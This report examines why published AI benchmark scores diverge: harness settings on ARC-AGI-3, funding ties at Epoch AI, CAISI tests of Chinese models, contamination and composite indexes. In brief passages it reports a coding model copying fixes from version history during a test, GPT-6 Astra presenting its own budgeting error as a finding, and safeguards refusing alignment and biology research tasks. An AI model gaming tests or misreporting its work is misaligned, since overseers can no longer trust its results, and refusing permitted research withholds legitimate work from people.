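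Epoch AI's limit on how much text a model could process per problem may have widened the gap. Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025, to a million tokens, because models were increasingly exceeding it, but that doesn't establish that o3 had exceeded it seven months earlier. There is also no direct evidence about OpenAI's harness, since Epoch wasn't involved in OpenAI's test and could only guess at what OpenAI had used.

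The change of problem set can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the older set means o3 solved 45 of 180 problems. If the newer set of 290 kept those 45, solving them again would have given o3 at least 15.5%. Epoch's 10% corresponds to only 29 problems, so o3 must have failed some that it had solved before.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released version for speed. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, also lists the changed model and the changed problem set among the causes of the gap in scores.

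These explanations can all be true at once, and no published test seems to vary them one at a time. Computing power and the change of model probably matter most, since OpenAI's statements support both. The 25% may well have been an honest measurement, but it came from a model and a setting that customers didn't get when o3 was released four months later. Chen's qualification was easy to miss next to a score more than ten times the previous best.

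On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar. The 2025 scores were therefore probably too low, but the errors would have lowered o3's score in OpenAI's test as well as in Epoch's.

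Models have since come close to solving all of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on it. Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Two are public, and the other 41 match the number implied by the percentages in OpenAI's launch table. A score of 98% means that Astra solved 40 of those 41.

### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published several tests of Chinese open-weight models. These models are convenient to check because a tester can download and run them without the developer's help.

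The first large report, from September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that some of DeepSeek's announced scores were also higher than CAISI's measurements, chiefly in software engineering. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because CAISI has since warned that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, harness and token limits.

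In 2026 CAISI explicitly tried to reproduce some announced scores. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the announced GPQA Diamond score, measuring 90%. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's report suggested that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks, which included unpublished tests, it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

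The pattern was similar for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced the announced scores on GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics problems. Z.ai had also claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But PortBench tests one kind of programming, and Z.ai's claim applied only when the models use similar numbers of tokens.

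The GLM-5.2 report also shows how easily a difference in prompts can make a replication fail. Z.ai recommends a mathematics prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, CAISI's scores on three other mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower. An evaluator who used the same plain prompt for every model could have mistaken this difference for exaggeration by Z.ai.

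CAISI reproduced the announced scores mainly to check its own installation for errors. The matches are therefore slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because a tester who looks for mistakes only when its scores differ from the announced ones will tend to end up matching them. CAISI doesn't say whether its first attempts matched.

CAISI's own results can also vary. Its July 17 report on GLM-5.2 gives the model 21.4% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the British government's AI Security Institute released six days later, gives it 24%. The standard error in the first report was only 0.9 points, but the two tests may have used different setups. The joint test was meant to compare Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with its rivals, so it provides little evidence about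 the accuracy of Moonshot's own scores.

A government tester also has interests. When the 2025 DeepSeek report came out, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The White House's AI policy directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, says it wants to secure American leadership in AI. CAISI's access to unreleased American models, however, depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says the two sides renegotiated these agreements to reflect the administration's directives.

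There is little sign that this has distorted individual scores on public benchmarks. CAISI's GPQA score for DeepSeek R1 is higher than both Epoch's and DeepSeek's own. CAISI's reports also contain findings favorable to Chinese companies, such as that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Outsiders can't check PortBench in the same way, because CAISI hasn't published it.

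Political pressure seems more likely to affect what CAISI publishes. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, and that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports appeared the next month, so any pause wasn't complete. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the reported blocking of assessments and the removal of two CAISI directors. In his letter (2026), he also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing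 on propaganda in Chinese models. If officials can hold reports back, the published ones may not be a fair sample of what CAISI found, even if all their numbers are right.

### Who pays the evaluators

Private evaluators have financial ties too, and FrontierMath is the best-documented case. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, on which o3 looked so far ahead, and the public learned this only on the day OpenAI unveiled o3. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

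Even then, Epoch didn't explain that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. That came out in January 2025, after *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by an Epoch contractor on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch later acknowledged, however, that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

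OpenAI had access to the solutions, so it could have trained o3 on them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to. Besiroglu also pointed to a holdout set of problems whose solutions OpenAI couldn't see. But Epoch was still finalising that set in January, after OpenAI had announced the o3 score in December, and Epoch's lead mathematician said it couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

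Later results give some reassurance. By October 2025, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch had kept the other 20 to itself. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from Epoch's 20. It did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, the opposite of what we would expect if it had memorised solutions. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and GPT-5 Pro is a different model from o3.

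After the controversy, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It now publishes a list of its funders and clients. Most of the listed money comes from philanthropy. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving has given almost $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. But Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists paid or collaborative work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. One of the 2026 projects for OpenAI is an audit of FrontierMath's data. If this is the audit behind the second version, OpenAI supported a correction that raised the scores of both its own models and its rivals'.

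Disclosing a payment doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it lets readers look for effects on the results. When xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results regardless of the outcome. It then published a score of 2% on Tier 4. Network errors had affected eight of the 48 problems, so xAI had some reason to object that the score was too low. This is only one case, but it suggests that paying for an evaluation doesn't guarantee a good result.

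Owning FrontierMath still gives OpenAI an advantage that funding a single test wouldn't. Epoch can test any company's model on the problems, but it can't share them with OpenAI's rivals without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI can study where its models fail on the problems it holds, even if it never trains on the answers, while Anthropic and Google can't. Epoch's private problems offer some protection if Epoch reports scores on them separately.

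Some tests are only partly independent. Epoch AI's FrontierMath results include 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer. OpenAI ran the model, and Epoch graded the answers. This protects against lenient grading, but the developer still chooses the setup, and that choice seems to have caused the o3 gap.

Evaluators who want early access to models depend on developers, who can refuse it next time. Lists of funders don't show this dependence. Developers also cite evaluators in support of their models. OpenAI's launch post for Astra quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch as saying that one era is ending and another beginning. Epoch can still test the model after release without OpenAI's approval. It did this with o3, and its score was less than half the one OpenAI had announced.

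## How the software around a model changes its score

A different harness may have contributed to the gap between OpenAI's o3 score and Epoch AI's, but only OpenAI knew which harness it had used. The evidence that the harness affects scores is much better for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, because both OpenAI and the benchmark's makers have published scores for the same model with different harnesses. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

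### The games and the standard harness

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently a model learns something new. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. Its official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which it does not publish but has to send to the developers' servers during a test.

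The score depends on how many actions a model needs as well as on whether it finishes. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the benchmark, the foundation defines the score for a completed level as

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number that a typical successful human tester took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and a model that doesn't finish gets 0%. Using fewer actions than the human earns a little extra credit, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last two make up 60% of the score. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

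The standard harness gives every model the same short prompt, which asks it to win the game and reply with its next action, but no tools. The model's whole reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes. But current models do much of their thinking in private reasoning, text they produce before the visible reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them.

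The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell. One level of a public game called vc33 takes a person about 50 actions, so even a model that played as efficiently could lose the beginning of the level before reaching the end.

This benchmark penalizes forgetting unusually heavily. If a model repeats an experiment because it no longer has the result, the repeat adds actions, and the formula squares the loss. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human action count on a level. The conversation is longest in the late levels, which carry the most weight. The choice of harness therefore probably matters much more here than on a test of separate short questions.

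### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. Some readers attributed the score to the model itself, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called it scandalous. ARC Prize had earlier reviewed 160 replays of two older models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. That analysis prompted OpenAI to examine Sol's attempts, and OpenAI concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness, the software around the model.

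OpenAI then ran Sol on the 25 public games with two features of its programming interface turned on. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next. The second, compaction, replaces an overlong conversation with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part.

Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, which makes sense because a model that still has its earlier conclusions doesn't need to work them out again before every move.

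OpenAI gave scores only for the two settings together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The company also ran this test itself, and it looked for faults in the harness because the official score was embarrassingly low. A company has less reason to look that hard when its score is high. Still, a 25-point rise is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and ARC Prize later measured gains of more than 35 points at every effort level in its own tests of Astra.

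The new score also led to a doubtful comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the models had played different games. Sol played the public games at Max effort, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games at High effort, the only level ARC Prize had time to test, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). With the standard harness, Sol's semi-private score was 58% of its public score. If that ratio held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score.

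That estimate is very rough, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. Its paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's scores are consistent with the paper's description.

### ARC Prize's test of Astra

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results for the standard harness and for one it calls the Provider Adapter, which uses the features a developer has designed for managing long conversations. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction, the same two that OpenAI had turned on for Sol. The scores and costs below are for the semi-private games and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

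| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
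| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At every effort level, Astra scored 35.9 to 80.5 points higher with the adapter. ARC Prize runs each test only once, but luck can't plausibly explain gaps that large and consistent. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than at Max effort with the standard harness.

The adapter also lowered the cost of the tests, from about $475 per game in the 62.7% run to about $342 in the 99.9% run. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

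The bottom row of the table is odd because, with the standard harness, Astra scored twice as much with reasoning turned off as it did at Low effort. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The adapter's 61.5-point gain in that row is also surprising. If there was really no private reasoning to retain, compaction would have to account for most of the gain. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require repeated runs with one setting changed at a time.

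The differences among the six adapter scores are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI announced the highest of them, 99.9%. The 98.6% in the embargoed draft of its launch post matches the run at Max effort.

### Comparing Astra with Sol

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's 99.9% score soon circulated next to Sol's 7.8%. The scores come from different tests, Sol's with the standard harness and Astra's with the adapter. TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had presented the scores together without mentioning this difference.

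With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, both at Max effort on the semi-private games. Of the 92 points between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% with the adapter, switching from Sol to Astra accounts for about 55, and then switching Astra to the adapter adds another 37. This split depends on the order of the switches, since the adapter might have added a different amount to Sol's score.

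The mixed comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement, but the improvement is still very large. Astra scored eight times as much as Sol with the standard harness. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, far below Astra's score on the semi-private ones.

Readers can easily avoid the mistake when the harness is named next to the score. Buntz (2026) put both results in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. But ARC Prize's own summary, *Results*, had no harness labels as of November 20. Its single ARC-AGI-3 column listed 7.78% for GPT-5.6, 99.95% for GPT-6, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A reader who has only that list can't tell whether to compare the Claude and Gemini scores with Astra's higher score or its lower one.

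### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize argues for a common harness mainly because it makes models comparable. If each company brings its own software, a difference in scores may come from the software. The foundation also wants to measure general intelligence, and it argues that a generally intelligent system should cope with an unfamiliar test without special preparation, as the foundation's human testers did.

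*ARC-AGI-3* also gives some evidence that harnesses built for the benchmark can mislead. Researchers were hired to build harnesses using three of the public games, and these harnesses were then tested on the whole public set. With the one known as the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The paper presents this as evidence that such gains don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three used to build the harnesses, so the gains did carry over to at least one new game.

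That objection doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no knowledge of the games. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. It argues that a harness without them underestimates what its customers will get, because their setup is different. This seems right for people who use those products, but it is less clear for developers who build their own software on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI still has to urge them to turn the features on and to stop using an older interface.

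Comparing models with people also gives some support to OpenAI's side. ARC Prize tries to test both under the same conditions, but people remember what they were just thinking, while a model in the standard harness can keep its earlier thoughts only by writing them down. Astra developed a compact shorthand for this. So besides learning the game, a model has to be good at taking notes, which the human testers did not need to be.

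Even a shared harness may favor some models over others. The Decoder reports that part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's. If so, the official comparison between Sol and Claude was uneven, even though the games and the prompt were the same.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

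Astra's 62.7% score is therefore useful for comparing it with other models that had the same minimal interface. The 99.9% score estimates how well Astra does with the memory features its developer built for it, which is more useful to someone who will run it that way. In September, ARC Prize decided to start reporting both kinds of result, with a label on each. This is a good solution as long as people who quote the scores include the labels.

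Other evaluators have to make the same choice. When METR (2026) tested Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness. Such help makes an outside test less likely to understate a model's abilities, but it also gives the developer some influence over how the test is run.

### What to ask about an agent score

Developers increasingly advertise scores for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. These scores can depend on what the harness keeps between steps and what tools it provides. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to solve the maze, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such tools.

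It also matters whether customers can get the same harness. TNW points out that anyone who pays for OpenAI's programming interface can turn on the two features behind the 99.9% score, but they have to know to do so. Customers may be unable to match a score that a company got with its private research software, even if they can buy the model.

The most important question about a very high score is whether the people who built the harness could see the test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens on screen, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% with Schema on the same 25 public games where it had scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

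Part of that result comes from how the team ran the test. It first used Sol at Xhigh effort, then reran every game that scored below 80 at Max effort and kept the higher score. This raises the total through luck as well as extra thinking. But it could hardly explain most of a 57-point gain over OpenAI's result, and Schema's method sounds useful for learning unfamiliar systems.

The score can't show how well Schema would do on games its designers had never seen. ARC Prize doesn't release the semi-private games for general academic use, so *Schema* (2026), a paper on the harness, also reports results for the public ones. A harness can benefit from its builders having seen the games even if it doesn't contain the answers. The builders can keep the changes that help on those games and drop the rest, and some of the changes they keep may help only on those games. As an extreme example, ARC Prize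 released its own demonstration harness, which scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that humans had made.

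## What private tests and practical work show

The designers of the Schema harness could see the games they tested it on. A model has a similar advantage if a benchmark's tasks or their solutions were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. The developer may report the resulting score accurately, and other testers may reproduce it, but the model will probably do worse on tasks that weren't in that data.

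### Tasks the model has seen or practised

OpenAI checked one of its own GPT-6 Astra results for contamination. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have read about those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second version of the test with flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored far below its 78.5% on the original.

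Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws could be harder to exploit. One could check by testing a model whose training ended before anyone published the older flaws. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, that set would be harder. Either way, Astra's 39% is good evidence that the model can exploit flaws it probably hasn't read about.

A model can also find the answers during the test. Software repair benchmarks often use a real project as it was before someone fixed a bug, and the model has to fix that bug. The coding model IQuest-Coder read solutions from the version history in its test environment, which is the record of every change to a project. A grader that only checks whether the code works will accept a copied fix. Testers can prevent copying by deleting the later changes from the history, but they have to notice the problem first, usually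 by reading what the model did and not just its score.

Prior knowledge sometimes explains less of a high score than one might expect. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI's researchers had models play Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old strategy video game that models know a lot about, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its runs in the old game and 35% in the new one. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but Astra also did better relative to top human players, who win an estimated 85% of their runs in the old game and 95% in the new one. Its win rate was a fifth of theirs in the old game and more than a third in the new one. If Astra depended mostly on what it had read about the old game, we would expect it to compare better with top players in that game.

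Developers can also train a model for a type of test without using the actual tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Such training is hard to detect from outside. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest score Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured on that benchmark. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where models also work through a command line but do scientific research, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for Astra. Training aimed at Terminal-Bench 4.0, the better-known benchmark, could produce this pattern. But Kimi also trailed Astra by 27 points on a private set of physics questions, so it may just be weaker at science.

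Benchmark makers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. A program can check a number or run a piece of code thousands of times for almost nothing, while judging whether a chart is clear or a research plan is sensible takes an expert's time. A high score may therefore be accurate for the parts of a job that are easy to grade but give little information about the rest.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

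Epoch AI tried to measure the parts of work that are harder to grade by giving models tasks its own staff do. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tested whether AI could take over his tasks. It failed all of them, but Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch then expanded the experiment into its Automation Reports.

In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

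Epoch graded the results with rubrics that list the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. A model's score is the share of these requirements that its output met, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch was happy to automate the task.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

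In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric might count this mistake as one or two missed requirements among many, but the mistake would ruin the study. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one for the same task.

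The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Open-weight models had trouble even with that.

According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. That is a strict standard, since new employees often have to revise their work too, and they get feedback that the models didn't. Epoch had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch had kept that task, scored it at 100% and weighted all 12 equally, the leading models' average would have been about 68%. That wouldn't change the overall verdict, but the test does leave out work that Epoch has already partly automated.

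Eleven tasks are also too few to distinguish between models with similar scores. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of its average is 20/√11, or about 6 points.

Epoch repeated the test with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in a round that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 17. Hong found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October, although Epoch changed its method of calculation in between. So a large gain on benchmarks wasn't enough for a model to meet the standard. It may still have brought the model much closer, because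 a model that improved from 65% to 90% would also fail.

Another Epoch project, *InnovationEval*, tests whether models can do original research. Agents try to discover a technique for training AI that works as well as one from a recent paper they have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement from the paper's technique, even with thousands of dollars of computing time. Using an unseen paper avoids contamination almost entirely, but the early results involve only one technique, and most human researchers might not have found it either.

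Some practical tests give less discouraging results. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It measures the share of projects in which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more projects to that standard than their predecessors.

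### Why composite rankings disagree

Most buyers can't run tests like these, so they often rely on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two best-known indexes ranked Astra differently when it launched in September 2026, and one of them changed its ranking within a week.

On launch day, September 3, Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. That was level with Sol at 60.9 and behind three Claude models, led by Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

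The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index. It dropped GPQA Diamond, where the top models scored nearly full marks, and added AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work on long projects, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about professional documents. It also doubled the weight of private, held-out tests to 40%. Fable 5.1 stayed in first place, but Astra was now 4 points above Sol. By September 9, Astra was level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points above Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

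| Date in 2026 | Index | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 3 | Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| September 9 | Intelligence Index, after the changes | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| October 27 | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 57 | – | 55 or less |
| September | Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 162 | 164 |
| September | Epoch's software engineering index | 164 | – | 167 |

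The rows use different scales, but the order within each row is informative. Between early September and late October, Astra went from 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 to at least 2 points ahead. The upper limit for Fable 5.1 in version 5 comes from the published ranking, in which GPT-6.1 Sol was third with 55.

The first change came a day after a disappointing result for OpenAI, so the timing might look suspicious. Artificial Analysis said it had been planning new tests for months and had held them back to keep the index stable during a series of launches. The new tests also didn't all favour OpenAI. Fable 5.1 and another Claude model, Opus 5, led AA-Briefcase, while Astra led GDP.pdf.

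An index like this is a weighted average, so the gap between two models A and B is

$$I_A - I_B = \sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

Here w is the weight of test i, and a and b are the two models' scores on it, converted to a common scale. A test on which both models score about 95% adds almost nothing to the gap, whatever its weight. When the company replaces it with a test on which one model is far ahead, the gap grows even though neither model has changed.

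Astra's results against Sol varied from test to test. On September 9 it was 19 points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 9 points ahead on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows. But it was about 45 Elo points behind on GDPval-AA, which draws on tasks from 44 occupations. An index that gave more weight to GDPval-AA would have made Astra look like a smaller improvement. Artificial Analysis removed that test from its index in version 5.

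Version 5 also shows how much the weights matter. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Astra was second with 57. Opus scored 46% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and Astra 42%, while on Terminal-Bench-Science Opus scored 59% and Astra 63%. Each test has a weight of 15%. If we dropped FrontierCode and gave its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus would go from leading by one point to trailing by 0.2. So someone who cares about science and not about coding could reasonably consider the two models equal. Six models led at least one of the nine tests, and Opus led only three.

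Harder questions also widen the gaps between models. In version 5, the gap between the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. It was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. The published test weightings imply that neither is in the 60% of the new index that uses private tests or held-out answers. The four tests that the company has described as private or held out already account for 55%, which leaves room only for one of the tests weighted at 5%. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence that open-weight developers had trained for the public tests.

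The difficulty of the questions seems a better explanation. For its private physics test, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Kimi scored 45%. If both models can solve the 30 easier questions, their gap on the full set would be about 15 points instead of 27. Removing easy questions is a sensible way to tell strong models apart, but it exaggerates the difference that someone with mostly easy work would see.

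Epoch estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together from all the scores it has, rather than setting the weights of its index by hand. The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Lee found that Astra was first overall and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but was behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. By late October, Astra's overall score had risen from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166, probably because Epoch had added more results. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

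### GDPx and another order

In November 2026, the top two models ranked in a different order depending on who tested them. Fable 5.2 was first on the Intelligence Index and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On GDPx, a new benchmark from the research company SemiAnalysis, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%.

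In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe choosing 11 fields for the benchmark, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, where they expect the most capable models to be worth their price. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. Fourteen outside partners helped make the 206 tasks. The tasks are very hard, and the best model on the day GDPx came out, Opus 5.5, scored 12%.

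Kan and colleagues call OpenAI the king of GDPx, but its lead of 2.9 points could easily be luck. If each task counts as passed or failed, the two scores have standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.6 points, so the gap between them has a standard error of 3.8, which is larger than the gap itself. Fable 5.2's lead of 5.5 points over Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model from any other company, is more convincing, at about 1.6 standard errors.

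Refusals also affect the ranking, because each blocked task lowers a model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have safeguards that block some requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology, probably because its rivals refused more often. SemiAnalysis therefore publishes a second ranking without those three fields. That ranking also gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main one gives none, so a reader can't tell which change moved a model up or down. Kan and colleagues accept that either ranking could be the right one.

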